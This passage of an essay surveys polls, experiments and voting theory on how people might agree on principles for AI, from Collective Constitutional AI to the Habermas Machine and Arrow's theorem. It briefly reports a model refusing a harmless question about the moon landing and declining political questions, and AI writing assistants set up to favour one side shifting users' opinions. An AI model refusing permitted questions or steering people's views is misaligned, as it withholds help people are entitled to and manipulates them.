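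Polls that did not use this format also found mixed feelings. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness are now nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often feel both. In Gallup's poll of 37 countries, an average of 72 per cent felt curious, happy or excited about AI and 41 per cent felt worried, sad or angry. Those figures add up to 113 per cent, so at least 13 per cent must have felt both.

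Mixed feelings make polls harder to interpret. A person who is both hopeful and afraid may give a hopeful or a fearful answer, depending on which feeling the question brings to mind.

### Americans of both parties

For its other study, the first Public Record, Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov survey a representative sample of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and weighted the answers to match the census.

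Respondents picked their top three hopes from a list of 17. Curing diseases came first, chosen by 48 per cent, and helping people with disabilities second, chosen by 36 per cent. The more likely explanation is that seeing disease on the list reminded people of it, though Americans in general may care more about it than Claude users do.

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. Among Democrats, 67 per cent were worried about job loss, compared with 62 per cent of Republicans, and 79 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. When asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 47 per cent of all respondents put legal liability for AI companies among their top three measures, and 27 per cent included slowing AI down. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. The survey was published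 by an AI company, so this unfavourable result is some reason to trust it.

Agreement between American parties suggests that a list of AI principles could avoid becoming one party's programme in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based, though it is still far from agreement between cultures.

### How wording makes a majority

The Future of Life Institute reported even larger majorities in the poll it published with the Pro-Human declaration. The 1,004 respondents were likely US voters who answered online on 19 and 20 February 2026, and the margin of error was 4.7 points (*New Poll*, 2026). For several questions, respondents had to choose between two opposed statements.

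In the institute's summary, the main Statement A described a future "where AI serves people, and does not replace them". Humans would stay in charge, nobody would gain too much power, children and privacy would have strong protection, and companies would be accountable for harm. Statement B described a future where "AI progress moves fast, heavy rules are avoided", companies rely mostly on engineering and real-life trials for safety, and the market decides what succeeds. Eighty per cent chose A and 10 per cent chose B.

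Statement A lists half a dozen things that most people like without mentioning any drawbacks, while Statement B lists methods without mentioning any benefits, such as earlier cures or a lead over China. Neither statement offered voters both rapid cures and protection for children. The result is good evidence that few Americans want speed for its own sake, but it doesn't show what they would choose if safety measures delayed a medicine.

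In a September 2026 poll for Politico, Public First presented the case for speed more attractively. The poll covered more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States. According to the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax, respondents could say that AI is already advanced enough and development should pause, or that work on more powerful models should continue because they would bring great benefits. Between 45 and 51 per cent wanted a pause, and between 31 and 40 per cent wanted to continue.

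People who had voted for Donald Trump also gave very different answers in the two polls. In February, 73 per cent of them chose Statement A and 14 per cent chose B. In September, they split 44 to 40 over a pause. A pause goes further than oversight, and the September poll also included a reason to prefer speed.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that respondents to a poll of 2,051 American adults wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and that most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. These goals may conflict, because the United States could achieve both only if China slowed down too.

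### What people want in different countries

Gallup's and Pew's global polls seem to conflict. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, despite high worry in the West. More than 90 per cent of people in China and Vietnam thought AI would mostly improve daily life. However, Gallup counted curiosity as a positive emotion, and people can be curious about something they dread. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) found that people in 34 of 37 countries tended to expect fewer jobs because of AI. In some middle-income countries, around four in ten or more were unsure.

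Gallup and Pew mostly measured what people expect from AI, rather than what they want from it. A Vietnamese farmer and an American farmer could want the same things from AI but disagree about whether they will get them. Expectations still matter to people drafting principles, because someone who expects AI to improve her life has more to lose from rules that slow it down.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asks people more directly what they want. Its surveys, called Global Dialogues, also let participants vote on one another's comments. In 2025 it held seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, according to its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*.

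The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the eighth round, in which 1,041 people in 64 countries considered how to share the wealth that AI might create. Two thirds were under 35, and all had reliable internet access. The survey averaged 16 people per country, too few to show what people in any one country think, and the organisation does not claim otherwise.

Participants chose between a society that guarantees everyone a job and one that guarantees everyone an income. They preferred the job guarantee by 52 per cent to 39, and it led in every region with enough participants to compare. The regions therefore agreed, even though people within each region were divided. A principle that guaranteed jobs would have majority support almost everywhere but would not be acceptable to everyone.

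People also gave very different reasons. Many of those who preferred jobs said that work gives life purpose and brings people together. People were much more divided over the claim that a guaranteed income would make people lazy and corrupt. Ten per cent of Buddhists and 75 per cent of Indonesians agreed with it, though both groups were probably small.

Forty-six per cent said AI's benefits should be shared because AI is built on shared human knowledge, and 32 per cent saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs. The two reasons support different policies. Under the first, a surgeon who keeps her job has as good a claim to a payment as a typist who loses his, while under the second only the typist should get one.

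Changing the question could even reverse the majority. When participants imagined that AI had automated many jobs in their community, 57 per cent wanted free public services and 10 per cent wanted cash. When they considered how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67 per cent wanted cash and 9 per cent wanted grants to governments or better public services. The organisation suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them, and 56 per cent did distrust their own government. People might also think that a global fund and a national government have different jobs.

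Human control may also be less popular worldwide than American polls suggest. In the same round, 38 per cent agreed that AI would make better decisions than elected governments about how AI affects their lives, and 28 per cent disagreed. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* had found similar attitudes in 2025, although participants did not trust the companies behind the chatbots. But people who prefer a chatbot's judgment to a politician's may still want to keep control themselves. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that participants in a round on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, valued convenience but not at the expense of control.

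### Whom should a driverless car save?

For *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues created an online game in which a driverless car is about to kill someone and the player decides whom. More than 2.3 million people made about 40 million choices. They came from 233 countries and territories, though only 130 countries supplied at least 100 responses, according to MIT News.

*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* explains that the strongest preferences, which held across cultures, were to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* notes that players also tended to favour people who obeyed the law and people of high social status. Countries fell into three clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The clusters mostly shared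 the same preferences but weighted them differently. For example, Western players cared more about the number of lives, and Eastern players had a weaker preference for saving the young.

Such differences need not come from deep values. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Japanese respondents had a much stronger preference than British respondents for putting pedestrians first. The researchers thought this might reflect communal values, but also mentioned lower car ownership and recent news about accidents involving elderly drivers.

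The game may also have created some of the preferences it measured. Players had to pick who would die, and could not tell the car to ignore age and status. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave people the option of asking for equal treatment, and most took it. That fits better with a German ethics commission's 2017 advice, reported in PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?*, that driverless cars make no distinction by features such as age or gender. If Bigman and Gray are right, a forced choice can hide a principle that most people would accept.

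### Why people dislike utopias

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tested whether any description of an ideal society would appeal to most people. He collected descriptions from books, wrote some himself, and had several hundred people rate the most promising ones online. He reported in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021) that none averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale.

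He thinks utopias tend to sound dull because nobody in them faces any conflict, homogeneous because everyone seems to live the same way, and alien because too much has changed at once. One of his examples is *Walden Two*, a novel about a community where people work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport or whatever else they enjoy. He found nearly every sentence of a summary of the novel attractive, but when he pictured the community as a whole, he saw fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

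Single features scored much higher. "No one goes hungry" scored at least 4.5, as did a world without violent conflict and one without discrimination by race or gender, according to Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia*. This may be partly because each added feature gives people another thing to dislike. If 90 per cent of people like each of ten features, and their likes are independent, only about 35 per cent will like all ten. The single features also left out how anyone would achieve them, so a reader could welcome the end of hunger without deciding who pays for the food.

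The most popular full description let people do whatever they wanted as long as they did not interfere with anyone else, much as Nozick proposed. This surprised Karnofsky because most of his respondents were on the political left, and the utopia he had written around government did very badly. But the winning description also promised that everyone would be rich and happy and have close friends, so it is hard to tell how much freedom contributed to its popularity. Karnofsky also thought that descriptions built on free choice were not very inspiring because they were too abstract to picture.

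### Does agreement fall when people have to choose?

The evidence only partly supports what many people who write about AI principles expect, which is wide agreement on general statements and on harms to avoid, but much less when a question forces a trade-off.

Support often falls as questions become more specific. In the Anthropic Public Record, 71 per cent of Americans wanted the government involved in AI. But of eight specific areas in the survey, only privacy (56 per cent) and child safety (52 per cent) had a majority who wanted more than a minimal role for government. Liability for harm reached 49 per cent.

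A principle can be specific and still popular. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 85 per cent agreed that humans should be able to understand, limit and override AI systems, and 77 per cent agreed with criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited AI systems aimed at children. However, most respondents could support the criminal penalties at no risk to themselves, because they do not run AI companies.

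People sometimes agree on trade-offs too. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 65 per cent wanted an AI fund to start where need was greatest even if that made it slower, and 64 per cent wanted it to serve the poorest regions first even if AI had not caused their poverty. Agreement may fall mainly when respondents would have to give up something of their own, but none of these studies tested that by varying who would bear the loss.

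The evidence on harms is harder to judge. The three popular features that Karnofsky reports are all absences of something bad. But in the Anthropic Public Record, a majority said they were not worried about 17 of the 20 harms listed. Worry depends on how likely people think a harm is as well as how bad it would be. In the Public First poll, between 22 and 33 per cent of people in each country thought the risk of AI destroying humanity was very low or did not exist, and presumably almost none of them wanted it to happen. Questions about worry can therefore make people seem more divided about what to avoid than they are.

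In the Public Record, Americans could flag as many harms as they liked but choose only three hopes. The 64 per cent who flagged job loss therefore cannot be compared with the 48 per cent who chose curing disease, and these figures do not show that Americans agree more about harms than about hopes.

A fairly simple, direct test would be to ask half of a poll's respondents whether companies should have to prove a superintelligent system safe before they build it. The other half would get the same question, but would also be told that the requirement would delay new cancer treatments by five years. Repeating the poll in thirty countries would show whether views on the delay differ between cultures or mainly among people living in the same place.

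## Whether a fair procedure brings people to agree

A fair procedure might help people who object to delays in cancer treatments agree with their opponents, whereas a poll would only count the objectors. Participants could choose a rule before they know whether they will be among the patients, which would weaken the influence of self-interest. Patients and safety engineers could hear each other's reasons. Or they could look for wording that both would sign, perhaps a duty to prove safety with an exemption for systems that only design medicines.

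Trade union members can abide by a vote to accept a pay offer for three different reasons. One becomes convinced during the debate that the offer is fair. Another still thinks it is too low, but accepts the text because a strike would cost her more. A third votes against it and loses, but goes back to work because he accepts the procedure. A list of principles for AI could also last because people accept the text or the procedure, even if nobody's values change.

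### Fair principles instead of true ones

The best-known argument for relying on procedures is in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind. Gabriel asks how people who will go on disagreeing about morality could choose principles fairly. He rejects the alternative of finding the true moral theory and programming it into machines, partly because he doubts that any theory we have is the whole truth. Even someone who had found the truth could not prove it to everyone else by evidence and reason alone, because thoughtful people hold different beliefs about value. If she built it into a powerful AI anyway, she would be imposing her values on people who reject them.

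He considers three methods. People could look for principles they already share, and he thinks human rights are a promising place to start. They could ask what they would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be. Or they could combine their views by voting and discussion. Among human rights, he says, rights not to be harmed have wide support but give an AI little guidance, while rights to food or health care give more guidance but have less support.

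Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed the argument in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They think it isn't enough for AI to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither gives other people a reason to accept what the AI does. Suppose an assistant helps a landlord write the harshest eviction notice the law allows. The landlord is happy, but the tenant can reasonably ask who decided that the assistant should work this way. Gabriel and Keeling would point her to principles that came out of a fair process.

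This argument is not neutral either, since it assumes that people are free and equal. Someone who thinks religious elders should rule will reject that assumption and therefore the result. A fair process among humans also gives farm animals no vote, so a woman convinced that factory farming is the worst evil might prefer imposing what she sees as the truth to losing a fair vote. Gabriel's argument is more persuasive to people who can imagine AI being built to follow someone else's idea of the truth.

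### Choosing without knowing your place

In the 1980s the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested which rules for dividing income people would choose behind a limited veil of ignorance. They put university students in groups of five and taught them several such rules. Each group had to discuss the rules and choose one unanimously. Then each student drew an income class at random and received a small payment in proportion to that income.

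The rules can favour quite different societies. Suppose there are three to choose from, each with equal numbers of poor, middling and rich people.

| Society | Poorest third | Middle third | Richest third | Average | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | Highest average |
| B | $20,000 | $35,000 | $80,000 | $45,000 | Highest average with nobody below $15,000 |
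| C | $25,000 | $30,000 | $35,000 | $30,000 | Highest income for the poorest |

The students hardly ever chose the rule that selects C, which Rawls had argued people behind a veil would choose. Frohlich and Oppenheimer reported in *Choosing Justice* (1992) that more than three quarters of the groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Polish students who had grown up under communism made much the same choice.

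Of the three readers who disagreed about "shared fairly", the one who wants a guaranteed minimum would be pleased. But the level of the minimum matters as much as the rule. With a minimum of $5,000, the rule would select A, and with $22,000 it would select C. Each group had to agree on a figure, and different groups chose different figures, so the procedure produced agreement within each group but not between groups.

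Frohlich and Oppenheimer also looked at whether people would continue to accept a rule they had chosen. In a follow-up published in 1990, students earned money by correcting spelling mistakes and went through several rounds of taxes and transfers, under a rule they had either helped to choose or had imposed on them. Low earners who had helped to choose the rule worked harder as the rounds went on, while the other low earners did not. This is some of the better evidence that taking part makes people accept a procedure's result, although the students were under the rule for only an afternoon.

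*Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports five studies with 2,508 people. In one version, participants harvested trees in a computer game, and some had much richer plots than others. An AI assistant could either help wherever it would add most to the total harvest, which favoured players on good plots, or help the player on the worst plot. Some participants knew which plot was theirs when they chose between these principles, and others did not.

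Participants who did not know their plot were more likely than those who did to want the assistant to help the worst-off player, and they mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. When they then learned their plot and chose again, they were more likely than the comparison group to keep their original choice, even when they had a selfish reason to change it.

This result seems to support Rawls, unlike the choices of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students. But what people choose behind a veil depends partly on the options they are given, and Weidinger and colleagues did not offer a guaranteed minimum. Someone who wanted the worst-off player to have enough, and the largest harvest after that, had to pick between two principles, neither of which quite matched that view.

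The experimental veil also hides much less than the imagined one. In Rawls's version, people don't know their own moral beliefs either. Gabriel expects that behind such a veil they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control and might insist that AI help the world's worst-off people most. Experimenters can't test this, because they can keep someone from knowing which plot of land is hers but can't make her forget her religion. A practical veil therefore helps mostly with disputes over who gets what. It would do little to help Hannah's elders and her friends in the town, who know what they believe about a good life and disagree about it.

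### Americans write rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic was training its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and improve its own answers. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organisations produced this public version and trained a model on it.

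The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never come across generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests they could not meet through training, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275 statements.

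The researchers chose the winning statements by their support in each of two groups, rather than by total votes. The software sorted participants into these groups by how they voted, and one group was nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 90 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller group agreed, about 72 per cent of all participants would be in favour, but the score would be only 0.36. The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, which a statement would reach with roughly 85 per cent support in both groups.

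*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule over people who disagree. The objection is only partly fair, because the larger group could not outvote the smaller one. But the score protects a minority only if it is large enough, and its members vote similarly enough, for the software to identify it as a group. If 10 per cent of each group rejects a statement because of a shared faith or disability, the score is 0.81 and the statement passes.

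Participants agreed a good deal even before this selection. For the median statement, the gap between the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" was about 75 percentage points. But many statements were easy to accept. For example, few people would vote against an AI that is "as helpful to the user as possible".

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making AI usable for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, whereas the company focused more on bad behaviour. This reverses the usual finding that people agree more easily on what to avoid, perhaps because a rude chatbot does little harm.

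Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On questions of political opinion, however, the public's model seems to have declined to answer more often, so its answers resembled those of every political group slightly less. This is awkward for a model meant to represent the public, though it is to be expected if the public wanted the model to be impartial.

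The experiment shows that Americans can accept many of the same statements. It shows little about whether people change their minds, because participants voted on the statements without discussing them. The researchers then merged and reworded the statements into a constitution, which participants did not approve. They also left conflicts between principles to the model, although Berlin would have expected most of the disagreement to be about those conflicts.

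### What OpenAI adopted and declined

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge cases instead of principles, as Sunstein might have advised. Roughly a third of the participants lived in the United States. Each saw five to 20 requests that a user might make, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. On average, participants and the model agreed about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

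The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it sounds. The participants did not evaluate the text of the Model Spec. OpenAI also admits that earlier training on human preferences probably affected how its model interpreted the document, so the model might rank replies as people do even where the written rules don't require it.

OpenAI looked for changes that would bring the Model Spec closer to participants' preferences, and its own staff decided which to adopt. The consultancy OwnYourAI describes three of these decisions in its summary, *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025).

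| What participants favoured | What OpenAI did | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content aimed at a broad audience | Adopted it, whatever the topic, politician or party | It clarified an existing rule |
| More political content tailored to particular people | Declined | Risk of political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Need for more research and safeguards |

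Of these three changes, OpenAI adopted only the one that clarified a rule it already had. It put off erotica even though the participants' view matched what the company had earlier intended. OpenAI's reason for refusing tailored political content is good, even though this pattern of choices looks bad. A participant might like a political leaflet written for someone like her but hate living in a country where every voter gets a different one, and the study asked her only to judge single replies. A fairer procedure would have told participants the company's objection and asked whether they still wanted the change. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with them.

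*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, used the same data to examine why people ranked the replies as they did. Participants had rated and written criteria for a good answer, and about 15,000 of these criteria were usable. Many conflicted with each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion called for leaving out moral or religious commentary, while another called for explaining the Islamic context. The researchers published both the full set and a short version with up to four compatible criteria for each question. Because the short version leaves out conflicting criteria, it makes participants appear to agree more than they did. The researchers also warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

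To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues showed new replies to 685 of the original participants and 297 newcomers. When two replies scored differently on the criteria, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often, about 75 per cent of the time.

### The Habermas Machine

The political scientist James Fishkin thinks democratic procedures struggle to be equal, inclusive and thoughtful at once. A referendum includes everyone equally, but many people vote without much thought. A citizens' assembly is equal and thoughtful, but has room for only about a hundred people. Thousands of people can debate at length in an online forum, but the loudest usually dominate.

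Researchers at Google DeepMind hoped that AI could ease this problem. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published a study in *Science* on an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

A small group gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member writes a short opinion. One language model drafts statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predictions as votes to choose the best ones. Members rank those drafts and write criticisms of the winner. The system then drafts and ranks revised statements in the same way. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

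The study involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Tessler and colleagues claim a representative sample only for a later replication, though *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all the participants that way. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators just over 56 per cent of the time. They also rated the AI's statements as clearer and fairer. The margin is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The AI's speed may matter more, because it took seconds and the humans took minutes.

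Unlike the exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, this one measured whether people changed their minds. Some did, and groups were less divided afterwards. That alone would not be very reassuring, because discussion can also deepen divisions between groups. In 2005, Sunstein and two colleagues had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change and other disputed topics in separate groups. People in each group came to agree more with one another, but the two cities moved further apart. Tessler and colleagues found a more hopeful pattern in their representative sample, where different groups moved in the same direction on some topics. It is still hard to know whether people moved because they heard good reasons or because they read a polished text describing what their group thought.

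The round of criticism also changed how the system treated minorities. Its first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, but the revised ones tended to give minorities too much weight. In a group where four people want to keep the voting age at 18 and one wants to lower it, the extra weight may help the fifth person accept the statement. But an official who read it might think the group was more evenly split than it was.

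Some critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an argument by Volpe that Habermas never thought discussion should be steered towards consensus. People who are trying to understand each other may end up with a clearer view of where they disagree, and a system built to maximise agreement would treat that as a failure. This objection matters less when a group has to act. A parliament needs some rule on the voting age, so a statement most members can accept is useful even if their reasons differ.

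Independent tests have been slow to appear. The replication came from the original team, and outside groups have mostly built new systems instead of repeating the experiment. *Habermolt* (2026), for instance, argues that people still have to read, write and come back, however fast the mediator is, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. That could include far more people, but people who don't take part in the discussion themselves can't be persuaded by it. They might accept the text without changing their views.

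### Low stakes

Agreement is easier when nobody has much to lose. The groups using the Habermas Machine discussed the voting age but had no power to change it, and Weidinger's participants were dividing imaginary timber. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and entirely American. OpenAI's participants came from many countries but had to read English, which most people in the world can't do. None of these projects put people as opposed as a Saudi cleric and a Swedish feminist in one group, or asked an AI company's shareholders to vote on a rule that would halve the value of their shares.

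A fair procedure can bring people to agree when the stakes are high, but it may take much longer. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates argued over whether to favour those who had waited longest, those who would gain the most years of life, or those in the most urgent need. They took 20 years to agree on a formula with ten variables, which both doctors and patients' groups praised. At that pace, work on rules for superintelligence begun today would finish in the 2040s.

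### Who keeps the final say

Neither the 1,002 Americans nor OpenAI's 1,000 participants could make a company do anything. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the public exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The model trained on the whole public constitution remained an experiment. *Our approach to the Model Spec* accurately describes collective alignment as one of OpenAI's "public feedback mechanisms".

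The organisers also influenced the process before anyone voted. OpenAI chose the requests and the replies, and the joint team from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project chose the 21 statements that participants saw first. Neither asked whether the company involved should build more powerful models at all, although the Pro-Human signatories would have put that question first.

A company could give up some of this control without letting a crowd write its rules. It could promise to publish every proposal that wins, say, 80 per cent support in each of several countries, and either adopt it within six months or tell the voters why it refused. It could also let them vote on the finished text. *Apertus* (2025), which presents a Swiss language model, took a step in this direction by asking Swiss residents whether they agreed with the 11 articles of the model's charter, though the researchers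 had written the articles themselves.

The essay *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One* claims that no AI company requires outsiders to take part in amending its principles. It offers Ireland as a better model. From 2016 an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens considered the country's ban on abortion and recommended changing it. In a 2018 referendum, about two thirds of voters chose repeal. The losing campaign called the result a tragedy but conceded the next morning. Its members still opposed the change, but they accepted that voters had the right to decide. A company's survey gives people no reason to accept its principles on those grounds.

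Ireland could rely on a state that most of its citizens already recognised. The world has no such body for AI, so a global assembly would have to win acceptance for its procedure while seeking agreement on the principles. A right to the final say is also worth less if few people use it. The essay's author, who worked for an online organisation that let its members vote on changes to its rules, reports that only about 10 per cent of them voted.

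### When an AI writes the summary

A newer problem is that AI mediators can change the opinions they are supposed to report. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a short piece on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. They were more likely to argue for that side, and their own opinions moved towards it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) looks at the effect on readers. People in Britain wrote about political proposals with help from widely used AI models, and, as the title indicates, this distorted readers' picture of what the writers thought.

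An AI mediator can also narrow the choice without favouring a side. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers leading AI models give. If all the mediator's drafts are alike, people may rank one first even though none of them expresses their view. *Justice After Identity* (2026) calls this danger "alignment-induced consensus". Letting people write their own drafts would help, as would comparing statements from several mediators made by different developers.

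Many people are already suspicious of discussions run by AI. In a 2025 study, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed a representative sample of Germans and found them less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people. They also expected the AI-run discussion to be worse. People who like an AI's statement in an experiment may still reject the procedure when they hear about it on the news.

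Tessler and colleagues think a mediator has to be designed for fairness, and that the simulated election helps because anyone can inspect its counting rule. An earlier version of the system let its builders choose between rules. Suppose four members of a group love draft A and the fifth hates it, while all five find draft B tolerable. A rule based on total satisfaction would probably pick A, while one based only on the least satisfied member would pick B. The members might disagree about which rule is fair as well as about the voting age, but the builders have to choose the rule before anyone writes anything.

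## What voting on principles can and cannot do

Discussion rarely removes every disagreement, so anyone who wants a finished list of principles needs a rule for turning many people's judgments into one result. Economists call this aggregation, and the mathematical study of such rules is social choice theory. Its best-known theorems rule out much less than they can seem to, and they leave collective decisions possible.

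### Accepting each principle and accepting the list

The simplest rule is an approval threshold. The organisers at Asilomar required 90 per cent approval for each principle and ended up with 23 principles. Fewer than 90 per cent of the group may have accepted the whole list, because different people could have rejected different principles.

If exactly 90 per cent of a group accepts each of the 23 principles, the share that accepts the whole list can be anywhere from zero to 90 per cent, depending on who refuses which principles. It is 90 per cent if the same tenth of the group refuses every time. If each person has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing each principle, it is about 9 per cent (0.9 to the power of 23). It is zero if a different tenth of the group refuses each of the first ten principles, because everyone then refuses at least one.

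Real groups probably fall somewhere in between. Someone who dislikes one limit on superintelligence will often dislike another, which would push the share above 9 per cent. Organisers can find the true figure only by counting the people who accept every principle.

A shorter list is easier to accept in full. If people decide on each principle independently of the others, half the group will accept all 23 only if each one has about 97 per cent support. With ten principles, about 93 per cent is enough. But these figures count only people who accept every principle. A final vote on the whole list may go better, because people often sign a contract despite disliking a clause.

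A high threshold also favours whoever benefits from having no rule. If 89 per cent of a group want companies to prove that a system is safe before releasing it, a 90 per cent threshold keeps that principle off the list, and companies can go on releasing systems without that proof.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Voting by simple majority would fill such gaps, but it can produce a list that contradicts itself. Suppose a committee of three votes on a principle, a fact and whether to stop a system. All three members agree that the system must be stopped if and only if the principle and the fact are both true.

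| | A: Systems above a set risk level must be stopped | B: This system is above that level | C: This system must be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No member of the committee has contradicted themselves, but the committee has adopted a rule, found that a system breaks it, and let the system run.

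The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a starker case. Three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that they can do without the pay rise. But each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so all three vote against buying the guard.

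The system stops if the committee decides by its votes on A and B, but runs if it counts only the votes on C. Drafters who ask people about principles may therefore get the opposite result from those who, like Sunstein, ask about cases.

If the votes on A and B settle the matter, Ben also has a reason to vote dishonestly. He accepts the principle but thinks this system is safe. He can defeat the principle and keep the system running by voting against A. A dispute about one system would then lead the committee to reject a principle that most of its members believe in.

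List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, sets out four conditions that people might want a rule to meet:

- It works for any combination of judgments, as long as each person is consistent and answers every question.
- Its results are consistent and answer every question.
- The group's answer to each question depends only on people's answers to that question, in the same way for every question.
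- Everyone's vote has equal weight.

No rule can meet all four conditions when the questions include two separate claims, A and B, and a third claim, C, that combines them, such as "both A and B are true", so drafters have to give up at least one condition. Letting the votes on A and B settle C gives up the third condition, because the answer to C then doesn't depend on how people voted on C.

High thresholds only partly meet the second condition, because they leave some questions unanswered, but they make contradictions much less likely. If nine principles each have at least 90 per cent support, at most 10 per cent of the group opposes each one. At most 90 per cent therefore opposes at least one of the nine, so somebody must accept them all. If everyone's views are consistent, those nine principles can't contradict each other, and a contradiction at that threshold would have to involve at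 least ten.

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) gives a more hopeful result. Suppose an odd number of people can stand in a line, perhaps from the most cautious to the boldest, so that on every question those who say yes are all at one end. The majority will then always agree with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. Amira, Ben and Chloe can't form such a line, because each of them is alone on one question and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

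### Putting principles in order

People who accept the same principles may still disagree about which should take priority. Suppose one voter ranks safety first, then privacy, then openness. A second ranks privacy first, then openness, then safety. A third ranks openness first, then safety, then privacy. Two of the three put safety above privacy, two put privacy above openness, and two put openness above safety, so the majority's ranking is circular and no principle comes first.

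The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785. It lets whoever sets the order of voting influence the result. If the group first compares safety with privacy, safety wins and then loses to openness. If it first compares privacy with openness, privacy wins and then loses to safety.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a much wider class of rules has some such defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains his conditions, which in plain words are:

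- The rule can handle any rankings people might have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group's ranking always follows.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

When there are three or more options, no rule that combines rankings meets all five conditions.

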